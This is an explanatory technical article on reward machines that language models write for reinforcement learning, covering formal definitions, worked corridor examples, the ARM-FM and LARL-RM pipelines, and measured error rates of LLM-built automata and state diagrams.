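# Common errors in task automata written by language models

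## Reward machines and how a language model writes one

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that defines the rewards for a reinforcement-learning agent. Such an agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to write the function that produces those numbers. For the task "reach the door", one line of code is enough, because the reward depends only on the agent's position. For "fetch the key, then reach the door", the reward also depends on whether the agent fetched the key first. Researchers call a reward that depends on history in this way non-Markovian. A reward machine can produce such rewards because its state records how much of the task is done. Events in the environment move the machine from one state to another, and its transitions give the rewards.

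Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed reward machines in 2018, and their paper *Reward Machines* (2020) is the standard account. At first experts drew the machines by hand, but researchers now also ask large language models to write them from a plain description of the task. The machines these models write have recurring defects. They omit states, put subgoals in an order the task doesn't require, or have no failure state for a fatal mistake to lead to. Since the machine determines what earns reward, these defects change what the agent learns to do.

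### The formal definition

Definitions differ a little between papers. A current one comes from Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, for whom a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, P, δᵤ, δᵣ, u₀, u_A, u_R⟩:

- U is a finite set of states.
- P is a finite set of propositions. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about the current step, such as "the agent holds the key".
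- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U is the transition function. 2^P is the set of all subsets of P, so δᵤ takes the present state and the set of propositions true at this step, and returns exactly one next state.
- δᵣ : U × U → ℝ is the reward function, which attaches a number to each move from one state to another.
- u₀ is the initial state, u_A the accepting state (the task is done) and u_R the rejecting state (the task has failed for good).

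The accepting and rejecting states are normally absorbing, meaning the machine never leaves them. Toro Icarte and colleagues define only a set of terminal states, without labelling them as success or failure, and leave the set empty for tasks that never end, such as a patrol.

Diagrams and generated text label each transition with a guard instead of listing all the subsets of P. A guard is a condition on the propositions that must hold for the transition to fire, such as "at the office and not on a decoration".

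An episode produces a trace L₀, L₁, …, Lₙ, where L_i is the set of propositions that held at step i. The machine starts in v₀ = u₀ and moves by v_{i+1} = δᵤ(v_i, L_i). Parac and colleagues sort traces into goal traces, which end in success, dead-end traces, which end in failure, and incomplete traces, which have not yet ended in either. A correct machine finishes in u_A on goal traces, in u_R on dead-end traces, and in neither state on incomplete traces.

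### A task with two items, a workbench and lava

An example task is "collect wood and iron in any order, then use the workbench; never step on lava". It adapts two specifications from *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, which uses a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. One is to make a bridge by collecting wood and iron in any order and then using the factory, and the other is to always avoid zombies. Here the agent collects an item or uses the workbench by standing on its cell.

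The task uses four propositions, wood, iron, bench and lava, each true when the agent stands on a cell containing that thing. These have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, but if every cell holds at most one thing, only five can occur: the empty set and the four subsets with one proposition. The reference machine, which is the correct machine for the task, has six states.

| State | Progress | wood | iron | bench | lava | none |
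|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | nothing collected | uW | uI | u0 | uR | u0 |
| uW | wood only | uW | uWI | uW | uR | uW |
| uI | iron only | uWI | uI | uI | uR | uI |
| uWI | wood and iron | uWI | uWI | uA, reward 1 | uR | uWI |
| uA | done (accepting) | uA | uA | uA | uA | uA |
| uR | failed (rejecting) | uR | uR | uR | uR | uR |

Every transition gives a reward of 0 except the one from uWI to uA, which gives 1. The table is this long because the task allows the items in any order. With two items, the machine needs four states, one for each subset of the items, plus two ending states, for a total of six. Three items in any order would need ten.

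### The labelling function

The reward machine's input is the set of propositions that are now true, instead of the environment state itself. A labelling function L : S × A × S → 2^P computes this set from the environment state before the action, the action, and the state after. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' grid worlds, the function looks up what lies on the agent's cell. Labelling is much harder in robotics or with camera images. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge from each image which propositions hold.

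They also separate lasting propositions from momentary ones. "The drawer is open" stays true until something closes the drawer, while "the agent has just picked up the red box" is true for a single step. The proposition wood in the example is true only while the agent stands on the wood, so only the machine's state records that the agent has been there. A proposition such as "the agent is carrying wood" would stay true as the agent moved away, but could turn false again if the agent dropped the wood.

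A wrong label can send a correct machine into the wrong state. Parac and Ardon measured how often this happens by flipping each label at random in a grid world where the agent had to visit six objects under ordering rules. With a flip rate of 2%, a machine that treated every label as true entered a wrong state in 46% of episodes. These errors would occur even with a perfect machine, so they need to be separated from errors in the machine's table.

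### Discounting, and two corridors

Reinforcement-learning agents usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received after one step is worth 0.9, after two steps 0.81, and after T steps 0.9^T. Ten steps bring it down to 0.349 and twenty to 0.122. (Toro Icarte and colleagues leave the reward for the first action undiscounted, which makes the exponent T − 1. That multiplies every total by the same 1/0.9 and so never changes which behaviour is best.)

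The task takes place in a corridor of numbered cells. The agent starts at cell 0 and moves one cell left or right per step.

| | Iron | Wood | Workbench | Shortest solution | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 → 10, 10 steps | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 |
| Layout 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 → 8 → 4, 12 steps | 0.9¹² = 0.282 |

Neither corridor currently contains lava, but the machine still covers it because the machine describes the task and should work on any map.

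In Layout 1 the agent only walks right. The machine moves to uI at step 2, to uWI at step 8 and to uA at step 10, where it gives the reward. In Layout 2 the agent passes the workbench at step 4 carrying only iron, so the machine stays in uI and gives no reward. The agent then has to walk on to the wood and return to the workbench.

### Learning over pairs of states

Layout 2 also shows why the agent needs to know the machine's state. On cell 5, the agent should go right if it has only iron and left if it has both items. If it always goes right from cell 5, it never returns to the workbench, and if it always goes left, it never fetches the wood.

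Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore let the agent learn over pairs ⟨s, u⟩, where s is the environment state and u the machine state. The reward then depends only on the current pair and the action, and any ordinary learning algorithm applies. Q-learning, for example, estimates a value q for every action in every situation. After action a leads from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with reward r, it moves q(s, u, a) towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. If learning converges, the values at cell 5 are as follows. With the machine in uI, going right reaches the reward in 7 steps and is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478, while going left takes two extra steps and is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.387. With the machine in uWI, going left is worth 0.9 and going right 0.729.

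Because the table is known, the agent can also learn about every machine state from a single real step. When it walks onto the workbench in state uI, it can also work out that the same step in state uWI would have earned 1, and update that value too. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that this replay beat plain learning over pairs in all their experiments. However, a wrong entry in the table also produces wrong updates for machine states the agent has not yet reached.

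### How ARM-FM gets a machine out of a language model

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline with the most fully published prompts and machines, Automated Reward Machines via Foundation Models. A foundation model (GPT-4o for most tasks) receives a description of the task and an image of the environment, and writes the machine, the code for the labelling function, and a one-sentence instruction for each machine state. An embedding model turns each instruction into a vector, which the agent's policy receives in place of the state number, so learning to "pick up a blue key" in one task can help with "pick up a red key" in another.

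The generator's prompt for DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square, begins with a short list of the objects and of how an episode ends, then gives the mission in one sentence. Five requirements follow. The machine must densify the reward, that is, pay for intermediate progress. Its events must be true-or-false conditions on the environment, never raw actions such as "turn left". It must have as few states and transitions as possible. It must follow a fixed plain-text format, and its event names must be valid names for Python functions. In that format the reference machine for the wood-and-iron task looks like this:

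```
REWARD_MACHINE:
STATES: u0, uW, uI, uWI, uA, uR
INITIAL_STATE: u0
TRANSITION_FUNCTION:
(u0, wood) -> uW
(u0, iron) -> uI
(u0, lava) -> uR
(u0, else) -> u0
(uW, iron) -> uWI
(uW, lava) -> uR
(uW, else) -> uW
(uI, wood) -> uWI
(uI, lava) -> uR
(uI, else) -> uI
(uWI, bench) -> uA
(uWI, lava) -> uR
(uWI, else) -> uWI
(uA, else) -> uA
(uR, else) -> uR
REWARD_FUNCTION:
(uWI, bench, uA) -> 1
```

The "else" lines mean that any event not listed for a state leaves the machine in that state. The format omits rewards of zero. It also has no line that marks a state as accepting or rejecting, although Creus Castanver and colleagues' formal definition includes a set of final states. A reader has to recognise uA and uR by their lack of outgoing transitions, and can tell success from failure only by the reward.

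The prompt requires dense reward, so a model following it would be unlikely to give only a single reward of 1. If it also gave 0.2 the first time the agent collected each item, the shortest walk in Layout 1 would earn 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.9⁸ + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.597, and the first reward would arrive after two steps instead of ten. The early reward matters because an agent exploring at random may take a very long time to find a reward that requires doing three things in the right order.

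A second model, the critic, then reviews the draft against a checklist:

- The machine uses the fewest possible states and transitions.
- Every event is a condition on the environment.
- Either an explicit transition or the else line covers every possible change in the key conditions.
- Progress earns reward, regress earns a penalty or nothing, and the amounts leave no room for reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward without doing the task.
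- The order of states enforces the logic of the mission, with no unreachable states and no unintended loops.
- The text follows the format.

The critic either returns a verdict of no changes needed or lists the fixes required in the generator's next attempt. This process took three rounds for DoorKey.

The list is sensible and already names several of the defects that turn up in practice. But the critic is a language model reading text. Nobody runs the machine on example traces at this stage, and Creus Castanver and colleagues leave formal verification to future work. The demand for compactness may also conflict with the other items on the list. In the wood-and-iron task, uW and uI look like near duplicates, so a reviewer told to minimise states has a reason to suggest dropping one.

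Once the machine is settled, another generator and critic write the labelling code. Each event in the machine gets one Python function with exactly the same name. The function takes the environment as its only argument and returns true or false. The prompt lists the attributes the code may use, such as the agent's position and the object it carries. In the example, `wood` would return true if the agent's cell contains wood.

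A person can take the critic's place in any round. The generator then sees the person's comment, written in ordinary English, along with all earlier drafts and comments. Creus Castanver and colleagues tabulate seven environments or groups of environments, and people intervened in three, once because a transition was missing, once because the machine gave rewards too rarely, and once to rescale the rewards. For 1,000 generated tasks, they used another language model as the judge. On three long grid-world tasks, their agent using the generated machines reached near-perfect reward, while every baseline made no progress.

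### Three ways to train with the machine

How much a flawed machine matters depends on what else the agent has to go by.

Under **machine-only reward**, the machine is the agent's only source of reward. Parac and Ardon's system, RM-VLM, works this way, starting from recorded behaviour without rewards or labels. A language model first writes one set of propositions for all the tasks in an environment, then a small machine for each independent part of a task. A product construction joins these into one machine that tracks all the parts at once. A vision-language model labels the images, and the machine turns the labels into reward. An episode ends when the machine reaches its accepting or rejecting state. If the machine is wrong, nothing in training can reveal the error, because the agent just gets better at the wrong task. Parac and Ardon trained their policies on machines written by experts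 and assessed the generated machines separately, so their reported success rates do not measure the effect of this problem.

They also add potential-based shaping, a standard way of giving extra guidance. Each state gets a score Φ, and each step adds a reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state). Over an episode these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the scores of the first and last states. If every terminal state has a score of zero, the total added reward depends only on the first state, so the best policy stays the same.

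ARM-FM uses **added reward**, meaning that at every step the agent receives the environment's task reward plus the machine's reward. With the reference machine in Layout 1 and an environment that also gives a reward of 1 for success, the shortest walk earns 2 × 0.349 = 0.697, and nothing else changes. When the machine is wrong, the environment still rewards the true goal, and the effect of the error depends on whether the machine's rewards outweigh that reward.

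Creus Castanver and colleagues state a proposition that the best policy under the machine is also best for the original task if two conditions hold: no loop in the machine has a positive total reward, and the reward for reaching an accepting state exceeds everything the agent could collect without reaching one. Their proof is a sketch and leaves out discounting. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.9 for something two steps away that leads into a dead end, and 1 for the goal ten steps away. This machine meets both conditions, but at γ = 0.9 the dead end is worth 0.729 and the goal 0.349, or 0.697 if the environment adds its own reward of 1, so the agent prefers the dead end. At γ = 0.99, the value they used, the agent prefers the goal at ten steps, but on the machine's rewards alone it prefers the dead end once the goal is 13 steps away. The proposition also assumes that the machine's accepting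 state coincides with the real goal, which may not be true of a defective machine.

The remaining arrangement, **machine as hint**, relies least on the generated machine. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) built an early version, LARL-RM, around GPT-3.5-Turbo in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*. The language model writes a plain automaton, which accepts or rejects traces but gives no rewards. Only the environment rewards the agent, according to a true reward machine that the agent cannot see and has to reconstruct. The automaton narrows down the candidates for that machine.

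Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues call an automaton compatible with the true reward machine if it accepts every label sequence whose last step earns a positive reward.

1. The algorithm guesses a reward machine that fits the automaton, and the agent trains with that guess for an episode.
2. If the rewards observed differ from those the guess predicts, the algorithm stores the trace as a counterexample.
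3. If some stored trace earned a positive reward and the automaton rejects it, the automaton is incompatible. The algorithm drops it, puts the offending trace into the prompt and asks the language model for a new one. Each request uses up part of a fixed query budget.
4. A logic solver then finds the smallest reward machine that agrees with all the stored traces and with the current automaton, and the agent's learned values start afresh.

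When the budget runs out, the algorithm carries on without any automaton and learns from the stored traces alone.

An automaton is compatible if it accepts every trace that earns the reward, even if it also accepts others. The algorithm would therefore never drop an automaton that omits the iron and accepts "wood, then workbench", since every successful trace has wood before the workbench. This does little harm, because the guessed reward machine must also match the observed rewards, and visiting the workbench with only wood and getting no reward would correct the guess. An automaton that rejects a successful trace is more of a problem, and the algorithm keeps it only until the agent happens to succeed in a way it rules out.

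Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that, with long enough episodes, the agent reaches an optimal policy with probability 1 even if the language model's answers are as bad as possible. For an eleven-cell corridor, a six-state true machine and six-state automata, their proof requires episodes of 924 steps, while the shortest solution takes 10. In two small driving tasks, the hints sped up learning by about 30%. When they kept an incompatible automaton instead of asking for a new one, learning could take longer than with no automaton at all.

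Meshkat Alsadat and Xu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Non-Cooperative Stochastic Games Using Large Language Models*, extended the scheme to games between two agents and set the budget at 20 queries per automaton. They had found that GPT-4o gave a faulty answer about once in every seven or eight queries for machines of five to seven states, and that a budget of 3 occasionally ran out. Whatever the budget, the safeguard works only where the environment gives its own task reward to check the automaton against, and Parac and Ardon's recorded images have no such reward.

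## What counts as an error, and how often models make one

A generated machine rarely matches the reference machine line for line, but many of the differences are harmless. It may name its states differently, use two states where one would be enough, or give small rewards along the way where the reference gives a reward only at the end. Whether such a machine counts as wrong depends on whether it must accept the same traces as the reference, give the same rewards, or lead the agent to the same behaviour. A machine can meet one of these standards and fail another.

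### Three standards of correctness

Two machines are trace-equivalent if they reach the accepting state on the same traces and the rejecting state on the same traces. Parac and colleagues use the same standard in their trace categories. Two machines are reward-equivalent if they give the same reward at every step of every trace. A generated machine is policy-equivalent to the reference in a given environment if the behaviour that maximises discounted reward under the generated machine also maximises it under the reference. Trace and reward equivalence depend only on the two machines, while policy equivalence also depends on the map and the discount factor. Reward-equivalent machines are policy-equivalent on every map, because any behaviour gets the same total reward from both.

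The effect of an error can depend on the map and the training set-up. Suppose a language model omits the wood in the example task and writes a machine that requires only iron and then the workbench. This machine accepts the trace "iron, workbench", which the reference does not, so the two are not trace-equivalent. In Layout 1 this makes no difference. The wood lies at cell 8, between the iron and the workbench, so the agent walks over it and both machines give a reward of 1 at step 10. In Layout 2 the workbench is at cell 4, just past the iron. The faulty machine gives its reward at step 4, for a discounted value of 0.9⁴ = 0.656, compared with 0.282 for the correct solution. If its accepting state ends the episode, the agent can never complete the task, because the only way to the wood crosses the workbench. If the environment adds its own reward and only real success ends the episode, the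 agent receives 0.656 on its way to the wood and 0.282 when it returns to the workbench, so the correct walk is worth 0.938.

A model might add the reward line `(uWI, else, uWI) -> 0.2` to the reference table to encourage the agent to hold on to both items. The machine would still accept exactly the right traces, but the reward would favour the wrong behaviour. In Layout 1, the agent has both items at step 8. If it walks on to the workbench, it earns 0.2 at step 9 and 1 at step 10, for a discounted return of 0.2 × 0.9⁹ + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.426. If it stays away from the workbench and nothing else ends the episode, it earns 0.2 at every step from step 9 onwards, for a discounted return of 0.775, so its best behaviour is to never finish the task.

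In the ARM-FM experiments, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that the reward values in the machine generated for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, led the arm to grasp the object but not move it to its target. A person judged the events appropriate and rescaled only the rewards. In their machine for Craftium, a Minecraft-like world where the agent has to gather wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, the transition lines form the correct chain, but all four reward lines start from the first state. The rewards for stone, iron and diamond therefore belong to transitions that don't exist. As written, the machine gives a reward of 0.25 for the wood and nothing afterwards. The agent did learn the whole sequence, so the version used in training probably had its rewards in the right places.

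Reward equivalence, however, is too strict for machines that reward intermediate progress, as the ARM-FM prompt requires. A machine that gives 0.2 the first time each item is collected fails this test, but the best walk in both corridors stays the same because it already collects every reward at the earliest possible step.

Checking the first two standards is easy once a reference machine exists. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda, 2026) describes an exact method for machines that give an output on every transition, as reward machines do. A program runs both machines side by side from their initial states, records each pair of states it reaches, and tries every event from each pair. If the outputs differ on an event, the events up to and including that one form a distinguishing sequence. If the program runs out of new pairs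 without finding a difference, the machines are equivalent on traces of every length. The iron-only machine has four states (nothing, iron, accepting, rejecting) and the reference has six, so there are at most 24 pairs and, with five possible events, 120 steps to compare. The search finds a difference after "iron, workbench", where one machine outputs a reward of 1 and the other 0.

### Over-acceptance and under-acceptance

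A machine can fail trace equivalence in two ways, and one machine can fail in both. It over-accepts if it reaches its accepting state on some trace that the reference does not accept, and under-accepts if it fails to reach that state on some trace that the reference does accept. The iron-only machine over-accepts. A machine that required iron before wood would under-accept, since it would not accept a trace in which the agent fetched wood first and then iron.

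When the machine is the only source of reward, over-acceptance is harder to notice than under-acceptance. A false success is often quicker to reach than a real one, so the agent finds the shortcut and its reward climbs. Under-acceptance tends to show up as an agent that earns little or takes odd detours. When the machine is only a hint, under-acceptance is the bigger problem. As the previous section described, the scheme of Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues tolerates an automaton that accepts too much but has to discard one that rejects a real success.

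Running a machine on successful traces can expose under-acceptance but not over-acceptance. Detecting over-acceptance also requires running it on traces that should fail.

### Familiar and unfamiliar automata

The most detailed measurements come from plain automata without rewards. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) tested three models released in 2025: GPT-5.1, Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The models had to construct deterministic finite automata, which read a string of symbols one at a time and accept or reject it at the end. The string corresponds to the trace. All three models answered all 50 factual questions about automata correctly.

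Shelat and colleagues then set two kinds of construction problem. Ninety came from textbooks and university problem sets, with solutions available online. Another 180 were new. They wrote 60 of these by hand, combining conditions that rarely occur together or encoding stories such as chess openings. For the other 120, they generated random automata with five to eight states and converted each into a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. In these formulas, + means "or" and a star means "any number of repetitions". The conversion uses Arden's theorem, by which R = QP\* if R = Q + RP and P does not contain the empty string. One resulting problem was b\*a(a+ba)\*bb(a+b)\* + b\*bb\*a(a+b)\*.

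| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, direct answer | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New, direct answer | 20.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| New, step-by-step reasoning | 16.7% | 51.9% | 23.3% |
| New, step-by-step with a worked example | 19.3% | 55.9% | 28.1% |
| New, four construction methods | 24.1% | timed out | 54.0% |

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered all three scores by four to seven points. Shelat and colleagues think the later steps amplify an early misreading. The limit of 4,000 output tokens may also have hurt, since it covers both the reasoning and the answer. The last row covers prompts that each required a particular method, such as building an automaton and then merging equivalent states. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained 25 points from these, but the published script sends every problem four times, once per method,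 so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

They read the drop from familiar to new problems as evidence that the models recall solutions instead of working them out. One pair of problems supports this. All three models solved "the third-to-last symbol is a", and all three failed when the condition became "the fourth-to-last symbol is a, and bb never comes before an a". Gemini's attempt accepted "aaa", which has no fourth-to-last symbol. But the new problems are also hard because of their size, with 74 of the 180 needing at least 13 states, so the gap reflects both unfamiliarity and size. Most of the published percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 90 or 180, so differences of a point or two mean little.

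Shelat and colleagues tested correctness by checking trace equivalence on a sample of strings. A program compared each automaton with the regular expression on every string of up to six symbols and on 2,000 random strings of up to 15, and two reviewers then inspected the automaton by hand. With a two-letter alphabet, the program checks at most 2,127 of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. Two different automata with 13 states each can agree on every string of up to 23 symbols, so some wrong automata may have passed, and the success rates are, if anything, too high. For the 120 generated problems, the researchers already had the correct automaton and could have run an exact comparison.

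### What went wrong, and what hints could repair

Shelat and colleagues identified six recurring failure types in more than 500 incorrect automata, but did not report how often each occurred. Some failures began with a misreading. For b(a+b)\*ab, which matches strings that start with b and end with ab, one model built an automaton for strings ending in "ba", which accepts some wrong strings and rejects some right ones. Models sometimes stated the condition correctly and then built an automaton for a different one. They also handled each part of an expression correctly but lost track of the boundaries when joining the parts, or started from a faulty automaton and made it worse by merging states that should have stayed separate.

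Shelat and colleagues list over-acceptance as a separate type of error. In one case, a model working on b(a+b)\*ab reached a point where the string could either end or continue, provided it finished with another "ab". The model wrote that anything could follow, dropping the requirement for the final "ab". The equivalent mistake in a reward machine would be to declare a task finished at a state that still has a condition attached. Shelat and colleagues observed that models often checked their work only on strings that should be accepted, which cannot reveal over-acceptance.

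The remaining type is redundant or unreachable states. Under trace equivalence these are untidy but not wrong, because a state that no path reaches cannot affect any trace. They matter when the task depends on the unreachable state.

Shelat and colleagues then gave the models up to three hints on the problems they had failed. The first hint listed strings that the automaton got wrong. For the long expression quoted above, it listed "ba", "bba" and "baa", which belong to the language but were rejected by the automaton. The second hint named the kind of mistake. The third explained that the starred part allows any mixture of its two options and that the automaton wrongly accepts "aabab".

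| Share of the initially failed problems | GPT-5.1 | Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, fixed by the first hint | 60.1% | 85.3% | 57.5% |
| Medium, fixed by the first hint | 10.1% | 39.2% | 49.1% |
| Medium, never fixed | 37.6% | 19.8% | 26.0% |
| Hard, fixed by the first hint | 30.8% | 52.9% | 31.8% |
| Hard, never fixed | 53.9% | 39.2% | 45.0% |

The models eventually repaired their answers to every easy problem, but between two fifths and a little over half of the hard ones were still wrong after the last hint. When an automaton's states don't record the right facts, fixing the reported string isn't enough, because the automaton then gets another string wrong. These hints were also better feedback than an automatic critic can normally give, since a program with access to the right answer picked the counterexamples. The critic in ARM-FM has only the task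 description and the draft.

### State machines written from ordinary prose

Software engineers have run similar tests on UML state machine diagrams, which they use to specify devices such as printers and dishwashers. These diagrams have guards, as reward machines do, and also actions that the device performs. Graders match the elements of each generated diagram against an expert's solution. Precision is the share of generated elements that are correct, and recall is the share of the expert's elements that the model found.

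*Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on eight exercises from an undergraduate course. With a single prompt, GPT-4o reached a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.45, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.79 and 0.64. Both found most of the states but did much worse on guards. GPT-4o found about a fifth of the guards and none of the actions.

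*LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment* (Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on nine problems with 508 elements in all. A single prompt gave a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.67. The human graders found no invented elements, and precision fell short of 1 only because some elements earned half marks. The model then received a second prompt to look for six common errors, including transitions that the text only implies, missing guards, and several steps collapsed into one. Precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.85. Recall on transitions rose from 0.66 to 0.90, but the model still missed about a fifth of the guards and more than a quarter of the actions. The comparison is slightly uneven because the single prompt covered seven of the problems and the two-stage version covered all nine.

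In both studies, the models left things out more often than they made things up. Under the else rule, a reward machine stays in its current state when a transition is missing. A missing step towards the goal therefore causes under-acceptance, while a missing transition to the rejecting state lets the machine go on to accept a failed trace.

Prompting a model to be complete can reverse the pattern. Abdulkarim and colleagues also tried prompting about one event at a time, asking in which states it could occur and what it would do. GPT-4o's recall rose to 0.69, but its precision fell to 0.27. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall barely changed, and its precision fell to 0.20. ARM-FM's critic similarly requires the machine to handle every change in the key conditions, though it lets the else line cover the irrelevant ones.

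### Language models as judges

Human grading is slow, so Creus Castanyer and colleagues used a language model to grade machines in bulk. They took 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world that generates its own rules and goals, and had open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families write the machine, the labelling code and the state instructions for each. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 scored the results, and no person checked any of them. Larger models did clearly better, with Qwen3-32B among the most reliable. Mistral-Small was better at writing a valid machine than at writing correct labelling code.

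This is reasonable evidence for a ranking of models by size, but weak evidence about how many of the machines were right. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the finding as one about syntactic correctness, and a syntactically correct machine can still accept the wrong traces. The judge also belongs to the same family as the strongest generator, and related models may overlook the same errors. Some errors got past review in the paper's own pipeline. The critic passed a machine that didn't account for the agent dropping a key, and nobody intervened to fix the misplaced rewards in Craftium. The problem with the Meta-World rewards appeared only when an agent trained on them.

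Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues gave three language models an expert solution and a marking sheet, then compared the models' marks with those that human graders had settled on. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.66 for GPT-5.5 and 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models were mainly too harsh, often giving no marks where people gave half. Still, GPT-5.5 gave at least some credit to about a third of the elements that people had marked as wrong or missing. Undeserved credit is more dangerous than harshness when checking a reward machine, because it hides an omission.

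A model acting as judge would also have difficulty tracing the machine's run without executing code. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested twelve models, mostly from 2025, on formal-language problems that include tracing an automaton's run. On the simplest class, the languages that finite automata can recognise, the models got every part of the answer right between 6% of the time (DeepSeek v3.1) and 42% (Qwen3-235B), with GPT-5 at 25%. An ordinary program does the same work in under a thousandth of a second. Running the machine on example traces in code is faster and more reliable than asking a model to read it.

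### Why the rates differ so much

These results range from about one machine in five to nearly all of them, and much of the gap comes from differences in what the model was given. Nguena Timo and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description with one sentence for every transition, so the states already had names and the task was close to copying. Shelat and colleagues gave a formula, and the model had to work out what each state must remember. Everyday tasks fall between the two. "Gather wood, stone and iron, then mine a diamond" needs a short chain of states, and GPT-4o wrote that chain for Craftium without human help, using its existing knowledge of such games. The exercises about printers and dishwashers also describe familiar things, but they leave many conditions for the reader to infer, and models miss those conditions.

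Avoiding large tables also helps. Parac, Ardon and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B write small machines that were joined afterwards, and the result was trace-equivalent to the reference in 114 of 120 runs, though these covered only twelve tasks.

The measures are not comparable either. Shelat and colleagues counted an automaton as a failure if it got a single string wrong, whereas the UML studies gave credit for each correct element. A model can therefore have high recall and still make an error in most of its machines. For example, the printer exercise that Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues used has 17 transitions. At their best recall of 0.903 per transition, all 17 would be right in 0.903¹⁷ = 18% of attempts if misses were independent.

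Most of the figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview write machines for the same nine problems. The three judges gave full marks to 73% to 78% of the elements in these machines, against 59% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. No human has graded the newer machines, though, and their higher marks may simply come from phrasing that suits the marking sheet.

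## Transition tables that are incomplete or nondeterministic

The transition function of a reward machine returns exactly one next state for every machine state and every set of true propositions. A language model writes a few guards for each state instead of listing every entry, and these guards may not define a function. The table is incomplete if no guard holds for some set of true propositions, and nondeterministic if two guards that lead to different states hold for the same set.

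### Two conditions on the guards

Let φ₁, …, φₖ be the guards on the transitions out of one state, with one guard for each possible next state. They have to meet two conditions:

- Determinism: for every i ≠ j, no set of propositions makes φᵢ ∧ φⱼ true. Two guards can never hold together.
- Completeness: every set of propositions makes φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₖ true. Some guard always holds.

*On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata* (2020) expresses these conditions in terms of the number of transitions. A deterministic automaton has at most one transition for each state and input, and a complete automaton has at least one.

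*NeSyA* (2024), a paper on neurosymbolic automata, gives a small example of transitions that are both complete and deterministic. One state has two guards, "not tired and not blocked" and "tired or blocked", and each of the four combinations of the two facts makes exactly one guard true. If the first guard omits "and not blocked", an agent that is blocked but not tired satisfies both guards. If the second guard uses "and" instead of "or", an agent that is only tired or only blocked satisfies neither.

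Language models handle guards poorly. In tests by Abdulkarim and colleagues, GPT-4o found only about a fifth of them. Omitting a condition makes a guard true more often, which tends to create conflicts between transitions, and omitting a whole transition leaves some cases unhandled.

Automata theory allows conflicting transitions. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its possible runs ends in an accepting state, and such automata recognise the same languages as deterministic ones, sometimes with fewer states. A reward machine can't use this rule, because it gives a reward at every step and two runs on the same trace may give different rewards. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) therefore allows gaps but not conflicts. At most one formula may hold in each state, and if none does, the machine stays where it is.

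### Counting the entries

The wood-and-iron task has four propositions, which can be true or false in 16 combinations. With six states, a full transition table has 6 × 16 = 96 entries, which the reference machine covers with 15 transition lines. Each new proposition doubles the table. The office grid of Toro Icarte and colleagues has eight propositions and needs 256 entries per state. *NeSyA* gives this exponential growth as the reason for writing guards instead of tables.

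On maps where each cell holds at most one thing, only five of the 16 sets can occur, which leaves 30 entries. The 15 lines meet both conditions on those 30 entries, but not on the full 96. In u0, the lines for wood, iron and lava conflict whenever at least two of the three are true, which happens in 8 of the 16 sets. The lines for iron and lava conflict in 4 sets in uW, those for wood and lava in 4 sets in uI, and those for bench and lava in 4 sets in uWI. That makes 20 conflicts, all on cells that hold two or more things.

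The reference machine is correct for the corridors but not for every map. If wood and lava are on the same cell, the 15 lines do not determine what happens. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) gives the general result that restricting a machine with guards to a finite set of inputs preserves its behaviour exactly on sequences of those inputs.

To cover all 16 sets, u0 needs five guards:

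| Guard in u0 | Next state | Sets covered |
|---|---|---|
| lava | uR | 8 |
| wood and iron, not lava | uWI | 2 |
| wood, not iron, not lava | uW | 2 |
| iron, not wood, not lava | uI | 2 |
| none of the three | u0 | 2 |

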